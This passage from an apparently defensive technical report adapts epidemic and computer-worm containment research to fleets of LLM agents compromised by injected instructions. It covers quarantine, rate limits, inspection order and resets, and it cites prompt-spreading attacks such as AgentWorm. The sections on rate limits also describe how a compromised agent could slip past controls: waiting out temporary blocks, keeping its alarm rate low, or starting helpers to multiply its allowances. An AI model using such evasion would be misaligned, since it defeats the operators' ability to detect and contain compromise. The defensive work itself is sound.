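Finally, the rule treats the work of a compromised agent as worthless. An agent that has taken in one false instruction may still do most of its job properly, and isolating it loses that work. If isolating an agent loses the operator c whether or not the agent is compromised, isolation is worthwhile only when p exceeds c/H, which is 57% for B. Resetting A would then be slightly better than isolating it, but the choices for B and C would stay the same.

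### Agents that share neighbours

The calculations so far treat each agent separately. This goes wrong when the operator's action on one agent changes the value of acting on another.

Suppose a supplier's agent is compromised, and the operator can't isolate it because it belongs to another company. Its messages reach the operator's payments agent through two parallel relays, which do nothing except process those messages. A compromised payments agent would do 100 units of harm, and for simplicity a compromise spreads across every link. Isolating one relay loses 20 units of work and prevents no harm, because the other relay still passes the compromise on. Scoring each relay separately would therefore favor isolating neither, even though isolating both would prevent 100 units of harm and lose only 40 units of work.

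The opposite error occurs when the relays form a chain. Isolating either one prevents all 100 units of harm, so an operator who adds their separate scores will count the same harm twice.

The three agents in the example could also interact this way. Suppose A's only recipient is B, and B is healthy for now. If A is compromised, it may compromise B, which may then compromise its workers, so isolating A prevents 10 + 0.3 × 70 = 31 units of harm. If the operator rate-limits B first, a compromised B would do only 22 units of harm instead of 70, so isolating A prevents 10 + 0.3 × 22 = 16.6 units.

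With a few suspects, the operator can simulate every combination of actions. If there are four possible actions per suspect, three suspects have 64 combinations, ten have about a million, and twenty have more than a trillion. For a larger fleet, the operator needs a method that doesn't simulate them all.

### Choosing whom to protect during an outbreak

*Data-Aware Vaccine Allocation over Large Networks* (Zhang and Prakash) studies which healthy people to vaccinate after a disease has spread to part of a network. Its method, DAVA, takes a map of contacts, a transmission probability for each link, a list of infected people and a fixed number of vaccines. It looks for the vaccinations that leave the fewest people infected at the end.

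For agents, the starting point could be the poisoned messages and files left after the operator isolates the confirmed cases. Vaccinating a healthy agent would mean hardening it or stopping it from reading those messages and files.

DAVA first merges all the infected agents into a single source, since links among them no longer matter. If a healthy agent reads from two infected ones, the merged link gets the probability that at least one of the two compromises the healthy agent.

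If the merged network is a tree, with only one path from the source to each node, the best choice is easy to find. Suppose B and C are both healthy and about to read a poisoned file. Protecting B saves 0.3 × (1 + 20 × 0.3) = 2.1 agents on average, counting B itself. Protecting C saves 0.3 × (1 + 8 × 0.3) = 1.02. An operator who can protect only one should choose B. In a tree, choosing an agent farther from the source never helps, because protecting the agent before it on the path saves at least as many.

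Most networks have several paths between nodes, so DAVA builds a dominator tree. One node dominates another if every path from the source to the second passes through the first. If a worker reads from both B and C, neither dominates it, so the tree places it directly under the source and it counts toward neither node's score. DAVA picks the node with the highest score, removes it, rebuilds the tree and repeats until the vaccines run out. If DAVA removes B first, C then dominates the shared worker, which now counts toward C's score.

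Adding one agent at a time doesn't always find the best set. Zhang and Prakash prove that the problem is NP-hard and that even getting within a certain distance of the best answer is hard. In one of their examples, removing one node saves five nodes and removing another saves two, but removing both saves eight. With the two relays, isolating either one alone has no benefit, so the method would choose neither. If isolating the payments agent cost 70 units, the method would do that for a net gain of 30, although isolating both relays would give a net gain of 60.

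DAVA still did well in Zhang and Prakash's simulations. They tested a faster version, which makes the same choices, against five simpler methods, and in some cases it left up to ten times as many nodes healthy. In simulated contact networks of half a million people or more, with 2,000 vaccines, it saved over 75,000 more people than vaccinating the people with the most contact. The advantage shrank when the disease spread less easily.

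An independent comparison, *An Experimental Study on Network Immunization* by Logins and Karras, was less favourable to DAVA. DAVA was usually the best method on networks where nodes had similar numbers of links, but blocking the nodes with the most links worked best on an artificial network with strong hubs. On data from the social network VKontakte, DAVA did worse than methods that ignore where the outbreak started.

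DAVA estimates the chance of infection from the single most likely path, so it underestimates that chance when many paths connect two nodes. This is one reason an operator whose fleet has strong hubs should simulate both DAVA's choices and a simple ranking by number of links, then use whichever does better.

### When the infected nodes are uncertain

DAVA requires a list of infected people, which an operator usually doesn't have. In *Scalable Vaccine Distribution in Large Graphs given Uncertain Data* (2014), Zhang and Prakash replaced that list with confirmed cases and a probability distribution over the unknown ones. This version, called UDAV, is also NP-hard. They designed several approximate algorithms, including one whose running time grows more slowly than the square of the network's size, and reported that these worked well on real epidemiological and social networks.

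UDAV's input is close to what an operator has after combining suspicion scores with evidence from neighbours. But the algorithms require a distribution that factorises, which in the simplest case means that each node's infection is independent of the others'. That assumption fits agents A and D poorly, because D reads A's output.

In a small fleet, the operator can avoid this assumption by drawing thousands of scenarios, each specifying which agents in the fleet are compromised. D would be compromised more often in the scenarios where A is. The operator can simulate each possible set of actions in every scenario and choose the set with the best average result. Unlike UDAV, this method can also assign different losses to different agents.

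### When picking one agent at a time works

A greedy method repeatedly picks the agent whose removal would help most, given those already picked. If each removal becomes less useful as the operator makes others, a property called submodularity, the method is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benefit of the best possible choice. The two relays don't satisfy this condition, because isolating the second becomes more useful once the first is gone.

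Whether the condition holds depends on how a compromise spreads. *Influence Minimization via Blocking Strategies* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares two standard models. In the linear threshold model, each node has a random threshold and becomes infected when the combined weight of its infected contacts reaches that threshold. The model is mathematically equivalent to one in which each node has at most one contact that can infect it, so there are never two separate paths to block. Greedy selection therefore comes arbitrarily close to the 63% guarantee, whether the operator blocks nodes or links.

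Under the independent cascade model, each infected contact has a separate chance of infecting a node, as in the example with A, B and C. Xie and colleagues show that the 63% guarantee doesn't hold under this model. They suggest starting with the nodes that the source can infect directly, then replacing them with others if this reduces the spread. If two agents could be blocked, their method would start with both relays and so avoid the greedy method's mistake.

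The relay problem is less serious when transmission is unlikely. If each step has a transmission probability of 0.3, the bad message gets through a given relay 9% of the time and through at least one of the two 17.2% of the time. Isolating one relay lowers the payments agent's risk by 8.2 percentage points, and isolating both lowers it by 17.2. Adding the two relays' separate scores gives 16.4 points, which is slightly too low, whereas the scores added up to zero when every message succeeded.

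Srivastava and Teng (2024), in *Overcoming Non-Submodularity*, turned this observation into a guarantee for the independent cascade model. If no node has more than d links and the transmission probability is T, greedy selection prevents at least this share of the infections that the best choice would prevent:

1 − exp(−λ/(e^λ − 1)), where λ = (1 − T)^(−d/2) − 1

In the earlier fleet where every agent has 4 links, a transmission probability of 0.3 gives λ = 1.04 and a guarantee of 43%. In the fleet whose hubs have 18 links, λ is almost 24 and the guarantee is practically zero. To address this, Srivastava and Teng remove the hubs first and choose the remaining removals greedily. If that fleet has 1,000 agents, including 100 hubs, and the operator can remove 200, this method raises the guarantee to 33%.

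Blocking links avoids the problem with hubs, because each link has only two ends. At a transmission probability of 0.3, the formula guarantees 55% no matter how many links the hubs have. This is another reason to consider cutting particular links before isolating whole agents.

These percentages are minimums, and greedy selection may do much better on a real fleet. They apply when the operator removes a fixed number of agents or links and treats every removal as equally disruptive. They don't cover an operator who subtracts a different amount for each agent to account for disruption. That operator can still use greedy selection, but should test pairs of agents that feed the same important recipient, because greedy selection is most likely to go wrong there.

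### Inspecting before acting

An operator can also inspect an agent before choosing an action. The value of an inspection is how much it can improve that choice.

Suppose an inspection of B is immediate and always right. In the 10% of cases where B is compromised, the operator isolates it and prevents 70 units of harm. In the other 90%, B keeps working. The average gain is 7 units, compared with 2.1 from rate-limiting B without an inspection, so the inspection is worth 4.9 units. The same calculation gives 1.6 for C and 0.8 for A. If each inspection takes 1 unit of staff time, the operator should inspect B first, although it is the least likely of the three to be compromised. Inspecting A isn't worth the time, because the operator is fairly sure to isolate or reset it anyway.

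A less reliable inspection can still be useful. Suppose it flags 90% of compromised agents and 5% of healthy ones. B's probability of compromise would rise to 67% if the inspection flagged it, making a reset the best action, and would fall to about 1% otherwise, in which case the operator should leave B alone. With these error rates, the inspection is worth 2.9 units.

Evidence helps the operator choose an action only if it could change the choice. The operator could check whether B has just used a new credential, as A did. If it has, the probability that B is compromised rises to 33%, and if it hasn't, the probability falls to 6.4%. A rate limit is the best action in both cases, so the operator needn't wait for the result.

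Inspections also take time. If inspecting B takes a quarter of the time until the next review, and harm and disruption build up evenly, leaving B unrestricted during the inspection reduces the net gain to about 4.3 units after staff time. Rate-limiting B instead raises it to 4.8. Both are better than the 2.1 units from a rate limit without an inspection.

### Deciding what to inspect next

With many suspect agents and limited staff, each inspection also affects which agent should be inspected next. *A Partially Observable MDP Approach for Sequential Testing for Infectious Diseases* (Singh, Liu and Shroff, 2020) models this problem for COVID-19. At each step, a health authority can test one person, and it quarantines anyone who tests positive. It never knows exactly who is infected, so it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible combination of infected people. It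 updates the belief state with Bayes' rule after each test and each observed contact. The aim is to minimise the number of infected people, added up over time, plus a penalty for each test.

Finding the best plan exactly is impractical because each additional agent doubles the number of possible combinations of healthy and compromised agents. Twenty agents have about a million combinations, and fifty have about 10^15.

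Singh and colleagues warn against maximising the number of infections found, because a policy could do better on that measure by letting the disease spread, leaving more infections to find. A company that judges its security team by the number of compromised agents it catches would create the same incentive.

A greedy policy tests the person whose immediate quarantine looks most valuable, given their probability of infection and number of contacts. This may neglect parts of the network where an infection is spreading unnoticed. Singh and colleagues propose looking one step ahead. For each possible test, the authority considers both results, updates its beliefs, and estimates how many people would become infected if it used the greedy policy from then on. It then chooses the test that leads to the fewest expected infections.

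Looking ahead can change the order of inspections in a fleet. Suppose C and three identical research agents have installed the same suspicious package, so either all four are compromised or none is. Inspecting C shows whether all four are compromised and is worth 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 units, more than the 4.9 from inspecting B.

An operator would have to change two parts of the basic model. The model assumes that tests are always right, but errors can make an outbreak much harder to clear. In a simulation from *The Cost of Uncertainty in Curing Epidemics* (2017), curing randomly chosen flagged nodes took more than 3,500 steps in a network of only 31 nodes when flags were wrong 10% of the time. The model also leaves out the losses that quarantine causes, so the operator should add the loss from each quarantine to the total that the plan minimises.

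## Temporary isolation and rate limits

Operators can't always inspect a suspect agent promptly, and isolating every flagged agent until someone inspects it would stop many healthy ones. Security researchers faced this problem in the early 2000s with worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without human help. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes, long before staff could check any alarms. In *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003) proposed isolating a computer on any alarm and releasing it automatically after a short time, even if nobody had inspected it. Their method would isolate the computer again if the alarm recurred.

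### Isolation with a timer

Let r be the rate at which an agent sets off alarms while it is free, and T the length of each quarantine. The agent works for 1/r minutes on average before an alarm and then spends T minutes in quarantine. The share of its time in quarantine is therefore

T/(1/r + T) = rT/(1 + rT)

Suppose T is 30 minutes. If the detector flags a compromised agent after an average of 10 minutes of freedom, rT is 3 and the agent spends 75% of its time in quarantine. A healthy agent that sets off a false alarm every 1,000 minutes spends about 3% of its time there. With the same alarm rates, other values of T give:

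| Length of quarantine | Time a compromised agent is held | Time a healthy agent is held | Speed of spread, compared with no quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 75% | 3% | 24% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 11% | 7% |
| 8 hours | 98% | 32% | 1% |

A compromise passes only between two free agents, so the last column is the share of compromised agents that are free times the share of healthy agents that are free. An operator who kept every flagged agent isolated until staff arrived eight hours later would lose almost a third of the healthy fleet's time.

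Slower spread also lowers the reproduction number if staff keep finding and cleaning compromised agents at the same rate. With a 30-minute quarantine, a reproduction number of 4 would fall to just under 1. But staff will probably inspect only the agents in quarantine, missing the quarter of compromised agents that are free at any moment. The reproduction number would then be about 1.3, so the outbreak could still grow.

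Zou and colleagues simulated a worm like Slammer among 75,000 vulnerable computers. The detector flagged an infected computer after 5 seconds on average, and each quarantine lasted 10 seconds. Infected computers therefore spent two thirds of their time in quarantine, and the worm spread a third as fast as it would have without quarantine. It would infect half the computers in a little over six minutes instead of two, according to the paper's equations. Each healthy computer had two false alarms a day, so it spent 20 seconds a day in quarantine. When nobody removed the worm, it still eventually infected nearly every computer.

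The formula assumes that the number of infected computers changes little during T. In a fast outbreak, many were infected too recently for the detector to have caught them. To test this, Zou and colleagues tripled T and cut the alarm rates to a third. This should have left the worm's speed unchanged, but it spread slightly faster. The error can be larger for agents. If compromised agents double in number every 10 minutes, a 30-minute quarantine holds only 56% of them at any moment, not the 75% the formula gives. The formula is also an average over many agents, so it is of little use for the start of an outbreak, when the first compromised agent operates freely for about 10 minutes before its first alarm.

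Short false quarantines do more harm when agents depend on one another. A job that needs ten healthy agents at once would be stalled 26% of the time if each were independently in quarantine 3% of the time. The operator could give coordinators a shorter T or a standby.

Zou and colleagues took the idea from the 2003 SARS quarantines, in which a person who showed no further symptoms by the end of the latent period could go home. A paused agent can't show symptoms because it isn't doing anything, and its context still contains the same false instruction when the timer runs out. The operator learns more only by inspecting the agent during the pause or by letting it continue on a copy of its job with no real recipients or tools.

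### Delaying contact with new recipients

A milder restriction slows an agent without stopping it. Williamson, in *Throttling Viruses*, observed that an infected computer tries to connect to as many different machines as fast as it can. A healthy one makes fewer connections, mostly to machines it has contacted recently. Limiting only connections to new machines therefore slows a worm severely but barely affects ordinary work.

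Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a program that keeps a list of the last five machines a computer contacted. Connections to those five go through immediately. Any other connection joins a queue, and the program releases one destination from the queue each second. If the queue reaches 100, the program blocks all further connections, since uninfected computers rarely had more than a few connections waiting.

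The throttle stopped the Nimda worm in a quarter of a second, after one connection got out. It took 5.4 seconds to stop a test worm that tried 20 connections a second, and the worm made five connections in that time. Researchers who ran the throttle on their own computers reported no problems, and it flagged none of the legitimate traffic recorded on HP's network as a worm. A wrong decision usually did little harm because the throttle delayed connections rather than dropping them. eWeek reported that HP later offered the software for its servers.

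Computers that serve many others don't fit this pattern, and the throttle has to exempt them. Coordinator B has the same problem because it hands out tasks to 20 workers in turn, so a memory of five recipients would treat most of its routine messages as contacts with new recipients. An operator should compare each agent's recipients with that agent's history over days or weeks.

### Where to put the limit

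A rate limit on individual computers slows a worm only in proportion to how many computers have the limit, because the rest keep spreading the worm at full speed. In Twycross and Williamson's test network of 16 computers, the Nimda worm reached all of them in just over 20 minutes without throttling. Throttling a quarter or half of them made little difference. With three quarters throttled, the worm reached only about half of the computers in the same time, and with all of them throttled it didn't spread.

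Rate limits on the routers that carry traffic between networks are far more effective for the effort than limits on individual computers. Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*, cite earlier work suggesting that such a limit slows a worm as much as limiting every computer behind the router. A compromised computer also can't switch off the router's limit. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, argue for containment inside the network because worms were already disabling antivirus software on the machines they infected.

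In a fleet of agents, the closest equivalent of such a router is a shared memory, a message broker or the program that passes on tool calls. A limit there covers every agent that uses that component, including any the operator forgot to configure, but not agents that reach each other some other way.

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues worked out what it would take to contain a worm across the whole internet. They simulated Code Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 computers in 2001, and compared two defences. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from computers known to be infected. Content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm, whoever sends it. They judged each defence by how well it contained a bad outbreak, defined as the 95th percentile of at least 100 simulations.

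If every computer took part, blacklisting kept worm infections below 1% only when it blocked each newly infected computer within 20 minutes. An infected computer took about that long to find a vulnerable machine, because it sent 10 probes a second to random addresses and needed about 11,930 of them. Content filtering could take up to two hours to react, because recognising the worm once protected every computer. Against a worm ten times as fast, blacklisting had to react within 3 minutes to keep infections below 10%, and content filtering had to react within 18 minutes.

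Even the better defence worked less well when only some networks used it. When 75% of customer networks filtered Code Red, it still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable computers. Filtering at the 40 best-connected networks kept infections below 5%. But the faster worm infected at least 18% even when the 100 best-connected networks reacted in under a second, because 0.3% of paths stayed open.

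Isolating agents one at a time is a form of blacklisting. If each contact has a 0.3 probability of transmitting the compromise, an outbreak grows when each compromised agent contacts more than about three others before the operator isolates it. At one new contact a minute, the operator has little more than three minutes to isolate each compromised agent.

Blocking the file that the false instruction came from, or the permission it asks agents to misuse, seems more reliable than blocking the instruction itself. Blocking the instruction would resemble content filtering and should give the operator more time, but Moore and colleagues note that a worm which rewrites itself for every victim makes content filtering no more effective than blacklisting. Language models constantly reword things, so a filter that looks for the exact sentence about skipping refund approvals would miss most paraphrases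 of it.

### Partial restrictions on agents

If the detector in Zou and colleagues' quarantine system could tell which of a computer's network ports looked suspicious, the system blocked only that port. An operator can similarly restrict only the agent's tool or channel that triggered the alarm.

Limiting how many new recipients an agent can message is the equivalent of Williamson's throttle. It suits an agent that normally writes to the same few agents and suddenly starts messaging the whole fleet. It does not stop a compromised coordinator from misleading the workers it already instructs.

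A cap on all of the coordinator's messages would also apply to those workers, but to stop 80% of the spread from B, it would have to block instructions to 16 of the 20 workers. The loss from their stalled work would be about 29 units, not the 3 assumed when the operator chose to rate-limit B. To bring the loss close to 3, the operator would have to let routine assignments through in a fixed form, such as a task number and a file name, and hold back only free text for checking.

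Making an agent's tools read-only prevents much of the direct harm that a rate limit still allows. A research agent that can no longer delete files or send payments can still search and summarise. Its own configuration should also be read-only. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the AgentWorm attack needed agents that could write to their persistent configuration and message one another, and that sandboxing, which isolates an agent from the rest of the machine, broke its infection cycle. But a read-only agent can still mislead anyone who reads its summaries.

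Delaying writes to shared memory gives the detector time to flag a compromised agent before others read its notes. Suppose each new note from a suspected agent is held for 30 minutes, and the store discards it if the detector flags the agent again during the wait. If a compromised agent triggers an average of one alarm every 10 minutes, the detector would flag it before the note is released 95% of the time, compared with 3% for a healthy agent. The other agents would work from notes that are half an hour old, which may be fine for background research but not for stock levels. A false note would also reach them if a compromised agent wrote it and then behaved normally.

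Human approval makes most sense for actions nobody can undo, such as paying a new account or deleting a database. Requiring it for every action would bring back the inattention that Anthropic warned about.

Limits on the size of an agent's actions are often more useful than limits on their number. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gave three language models a holding of 300 shares and, in half the cases, a fake report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the report, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the entire holding in a single order. A cap of one order an hour would have allowed that sale, whereas a cap of 30 shares per order would have reduced it by 90%.

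Ordinary software has to enforce such a cap. The same paper audited the code of seven trading systems built on language models, and none enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (an automatic sale once losses reach a set level) outside the model. One of them, TradingAgents, has a team of risk agents that acts by debating, and the system takes more than four minutes to decide.

### How agents differ from worms

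Williamson's throttle works because a worm needs far more contacts than a healthy computer does. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi proved that a worm which probes random addresses is certain to die out, however fast it probes, if each infected computer can make at most 1/p probes in total, where p is the chance that a probe finds a vulnerable machine. For Code Red the limit is 11,930. Of the computers they checked at a research laboratory, 97% contacted fewer than 100 different addresses in a month, and the busiest contacted about 4,000. They therefore suggest capping each computer's total at several thousand a month and thoroughly checking any computer that reaches the cap.

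The same rule restricts agents much more. At a transmission probability of 0.3, it allows each agent only three recipients between checks, but B needs 20 to do its job. The large gap between normal and dangerous behaviour has disappeared. To restore it, the operator has to make recipients harder to mislead. If that lowered the transmission probability to 0.04, the cap would be 25 recipients and B could work normally. The cap would also have to count repeated messages to the same worker if each message gives B another chance to mislead it.

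On a shared channel, one message may be enough to compromise many agents. In StockAgent, another of the trading systems, each agent's forum post goes unfiltered into every other agent's instructions for the next day. If there were 100 other agents and each had a 0.3 probability of being compromised by a post it read, a single post from a compromised agent would compromise 30 of them on average. A cap of one post a day wouldn't prevent this, so the operator would have to check the posts or reduce how many agents read each one.

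Compromise can also spread without exceeding a rate limit. Weaver and colleagues considered a company network with 256 vulnerable computers and a worm that aimed half of its probes at that network. If the worm kept to one probe a second, the rate Williamson's throttle allows, the number of infected computers would still double every 8.5 minutes. At one probe a minute, it would double every 8.5 hours, slowly enough for people to notice and respond. Porras and colleagues add that rate limits work less well against worms that choose their targets from information on the infected machine. A compromised agent has such information in its list of contacts and the files it shares with them.

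Weaver and colleagues also warn that a worm can detect temporary blocks, stay silent until they lift, and then continue below the limit. An agent that plans could do the same. If it set off an alarm only every 1,000 minutes, it would spend 3% of its time in quarantine, the same share as a healthy agent. Agents that follow a false instruction may also escape detection without planning to, because the instruction rarely comes up in their work.

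When a rate limit applies to each network address separately, a machine with several addresses gets several allowances. An agent can do the same by starting helpers. An agent with four helpers has five allowances, so the operator should apply one shared cap to an agent and everything it has started.

### When slowing an agent changes the outcome

Suppose the number of compromised agents doubles every 10 minutes, so that one becomes 64 after an hour. With a limit that cuts the rate of spread by 80%, the number doubles every 50 minutes and is about 2.3 after an hour. If staff can find and clean the compromised agents by then, the limit has prevented about 60 agents from being compromised. If nobody intervenes, the number still reaches 64, but after five hours instead of one hour.

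A rate limit can shrink an outbreak if it slows the spread while recovery continues at its normal pace. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) models agents that chat in pairs. In this model, compromise keeps growing if the chance of infection per round is more than twice the chance of recovery, as it is with chances of 0.3 and 0.1. If the operator halves the number of rounds per hour and staff still clean up as many agents per hour as before, the chance of recovery per round rises to about 0.2 and the outbreak shrinks. But if agents recover only when new messages push the malicious one out of their context, fewer rounds also slow recovery. The chances per round then stay at 0.3 and 0.1, and the limit only delays the outbreak.

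AgentWorm's figures show how much a rate limit can depend on clean-up. Zhang and colleagues modelled fleets in which people clean either 5% or 50% of compromised agents in each cycle of interaction, so a compromise lasts 20 or 2 cycles on average. Their most resistant model adopted the attack 40% of the time. At that rate, a compromised agent with five contacts per cycle would compromise 40 others under slow cleaning and 4 under fast cleaning. Capping contacts at one per cycle lowers these numbers to 8 and 0.8. Of these four cases, only the cap combined with fast cleaning stops the outbreak, because each compromised agent then compromises fewer than one other on average.

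Slowing the spread can also give warnings time to arrive. Porras and colleagues simulated 100 small networks whose gateways limited outgoing connections and shared alerts with selected other gateways. Alerts take time to accumulate, so a fast worm can spread before enough of them arrive. Combining the two defences worked substantially better than either alone. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) also comb ​ines a limit on new connections with a test that accumulates evidence about each computer. An operator could likewise limit B's free text while waiting for an inspection result.

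Limits can tighten automatically as alarms accumulate elsewhere in the fleet. In Weaver and colleagues' simulations, making every containment device slightly more sensitive after each block greatly reduced how many computers a worm infected once it had started to spread. But false alarms also raise sensitivity, which makes further false alarms more likely, and an attacker who controls a few machines could use this to shut down the whole network. An operator using this approach should cap how far alarms alone can raise sensitivity.

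## Resetting and repairing agents

A rate limit or a short quarantine does not repair a compromised agent. Restarting it is seldom enough either, because much of what controls its behavior is stored outside the running program and survives a restart.

### What a reset has to clear

A false instruction can return to a restarted agent from several places:

| What may be left | How the compromise returns | What the operator should do |
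|---|---|---|
| Context | The model rereads the instruction at its next step | Start a new session |
| Long-term memory | The agent retrieves a false note during a later job | Restore an older version |
| Files and startup instructions | The agent loads them when it starts | Restore them and make startup instructions read-only |
| Credentials | An attacker with a copy acts in the agent's name | Revoke them and issue new ones |
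| Queued messages and scheduled jobs | The clean agent reads them first | Hold them until someone has checked them |
| Helper agents | They keep following the instruction and report back | Stop and reset them too |
| Model weights | The model behaves badly even in a clean session | Return to an earlier version of the model |

A model's weights are a concern only if someone has trained it on tainted data, such as logs of a compromised agent's work. Every agent that runs the retrained model then has the same problem, so resetting one of them doesn't fix it. Tainted training and leftover keys both come up again in the OpenAI incident of 2026.

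The operator needs a version of the memory and files saved before the compromise. Suppose compromises stay hidden for three days on average and are equally likely to be discovered at any moment. A version saved three days before the discovery predates the compromise 63% of the time, and one saved nine days before does so 95% of the time, but restoring the older version loses more legitimate notes. If the logs show which message started the compromise, the operator can restore the last version saved before that message.

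Even a perfect reset may not last, because the agent's neighbours can compromise it again. Suppose research agent C was compromised, and its eight recipients also write back to it. Each recipient has a 0.3 chance of having been compromised by C and then a 0.3 chance of passing the compromise back, or 9% overall. The chance that at least one of the eight compromises C again is 1 − 0.91⁸ = 53%. A reset that works 90% of the time would therefore leave C clean at the next review only 42% of the time. At that rate, isolation is probably the better choice for C unless the operator also blocks the incoming messages.

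### Why resets need isolation around them

In *The Cost of Uncertainty in Curing Epidemics*, Hoffmann and Caramanis study how hard it is to cure a network whose nodes keep reinfecting each other. In their model, every node starts infected, and infected nodes pass the infection along each link at a fixed rate. A budget limits the total rate of curing at any moment. A cured node keeps its links and can catch the infection again.

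The infection can spread only along links between an infected node and a healthy one. The number of these links, called the cut, determines how fast the infection is spreading at that moment.

The size of the cut depends on the order in which the operator cures the agents. If ten infected agents form a line, curing them from one end to the other never puts more than one link in the cut, but curing every second agent first raises it to nine. The cutwidth of a network is the largest cut that occurs under the best possible order, so the line has a cutwidth of 1.

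A coordinator with 20 workers has a cutwidth of 10, and the best order is to cure ten workers, then the coordinator, then the other ten. Ten agents that can all reach one another through a shared memory have a cutwidth of 25, because halfway through the cure each of the five clean agents can still be reached by all five compromised ones.

Hoffmann and Caramanis build on work by Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis, who assumed that the person curing the network always knows exactly who is infected. With a budget above the cutwidth, that person can then cure any network in a time that grows no faster than the number of nodes. With a smaller budget, the time can grow exponentially. Suppose each link between the coordinator and its workers passes on a compromise once every 100 minutes on average. To exceed this network's cutwidth of 10, the operator must be able to reset more than one agent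 every ten minutes.

The method for curing with perfect knowledge treats nodes in an order that keeps the cut small. If a cured node is reinfected, the method cures it again before continuing. This requires knowing immediately where the new infection is.

Hoffmann and Caramanis study curing without that knowledge on a binary tree, which resembles a company where every manager has two direct reports. The tree's cutwidth is small, below 20 for a million nodes. Suppose a test takes a minute and is right 99% of the time, and the budget is a fixed multiple of the cutwidth. They prove that, under any method, the expected time to cure a fully infected tree grows faster than any fixed power of the number of nodes.

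The difficulty comes near the end, when only a small share of nodes is still infected. If all of these were deep in the tree, they would sit in many separate branches, and the cut would be too large to control. Some must therefore be near the top, where the infection can escape into many healthy branches, with 1,024 of them just ten steps down. An operator with perfect knowledge would see which branch the infection had entered and concentrate the budget there. But when tests are noisy, false alarms from healthy branches hide the real infection until it is growing faster than the budget can cure it.

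A much larger budget is enough to cure the tree in linear time without any tests. This works if the budget grows as any fixed power of the number of nodes, even a small one.

The theorem is less discouraging for an operator than it sounds. It describes how the time grows in very large networks, so it doesn't give a figure for a fleet of 50 agents. It also assumes that every node starts infected and uses a tree chosen to be difficult, though other networks that contain such a tree can be just as difficult. Its most important assumption is that cured nodes stay connected, because an operator can disconnect them.

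Isolating the coordinator removes all 20 links to its workers. If the workers have no other contact, the operator can then reset them in any order and at any speed, and a compromised worker that a test wrongly passes as clean can't compromise the others. However, all 20 workers have to wait for instructions while the coordinator is isolated. The operator could instead stop all 21 agents, reset them and start them together. This needs no test, because no compromised agent keeps running during the resets. For the ten agents with a shared memory, making the memory read-only during the resets would remove the links between them.

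### Resetting on a schedule

An operator can also reset agents regularly without waiting for an alarm. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) develops this idea for groups of servers that run the same service and agree on every result. Such a group gives correct results as long as fewer than a third of its servers are faulty, but a patient attacker could take them over one at a time. Each server therefore restarts from clean code at regular intervals, changes its keys and checks its data against the other servers. The attacker then has to take over a third of the servers within a short period, rather than over the life of the service.

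A hardware timer starts each recovery, so a compromised server can't postpone it. An agent's resets should likewise be outside its control. But agents usually do different jobs, so the operator has no majority of identical copies to check a suspect memory against and has to restore a stored version instead.

Frequent resets waste work, while rare ones leave compromised agents running for longer. Let c be the cost of a reset, λ the chance that a clean agent becomes compromised on a given day, H the harm it then does per day, and T the number of days between resets. If a compromise is equally likely to begin at any time between two resets, it lasts T/2 days on average. The average loss per day is therefore about

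c/T + λHT/2

which is smallest when

T = √(2c/(λH))

Suppose λ is 1% and the next review in the example is a day away, so that the harms given earlier are daily figures. The best intervals are:

| Agent | Cost of a reset | Daily harm if compromised | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 1 | 13 | 3.9 days |
| Coordinator B | 15 | 70 | 6.5 days |
| Research agent C | 1 | 34 | 2.4 days |

These intervals are probably too long, because the formula leaves out compromises that keep spreading through other agents. A compromised C misleads 2.4 others per day, so it would need a reset at least every 20 hours to keep the average number it misleads before a reset below one. B would need one every 8 hours. Each reset of B loses 15 units, so this schedule would lose 45 units a day, which is hardly worthwhile against a 1% daily chance of compromise. It would make more sense to reduce that loss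 first, for instance by storing B's task list outside its context.

Castro and Liskov stagger server recoveries so that enough servers are always running. Staggering resets also keeps a fleet of agents working, but a freshly reset agent may then be compromised by a neighbour that hasn't been reset yet. So it seems best to simultaneously reset agents that share a memory, and to stagger the resets of separate teams.

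### Repairing agents instead of removing them

A reset throws away all of an agent's recent work, good and bad. Several research groups have tried to correct only the bad part, mostly in teams of agents that discuss a question over multiple rounds.

Removing the agents that an attacker controls doesn't correct the ones they have already misled. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences, one that dealt only with the attackers and one that also dealt with the misled agents. With the first defence, the share of agents giving wrong or harmful responses after three rounds was 11% higher under memory attacks and 30% higher under tool attacks.

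The INFA-Guard system separately estimates whether each agent is an attacker and whether it has been misled. It replaces suspected attackers with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, and a language model rewrites the replies of misled agents. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut the share of agents giving bad responses from 67.5% to 2.1% under tool attacks and from 38.3% to 6.1% under memory attacks. It worked less well against misleading prompts on common-sense questions, where the share fell from 59.3% to 23.3%. Without retraining, it also reduced the share in larger teams, from 20.9% to 9.1% with 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50.

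The replacement has the other agent's role, memory and tools as well as its model. This works when every agent is answering the same question, but replacing coordinator B with a copy of a worker would leave 20 workers without instructions.

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that suits a coordinator better. It starts a new agent with the suspect's role and links but none of its memories, then isolates the suspect. If this reduced the loss from resetting B from 15 units to less than about 4.7, a reset would be better than a rate limit even at B's 10% probability of compromise. But a new agent that runs the same model would still have any bad behaviour that comes from the weights.

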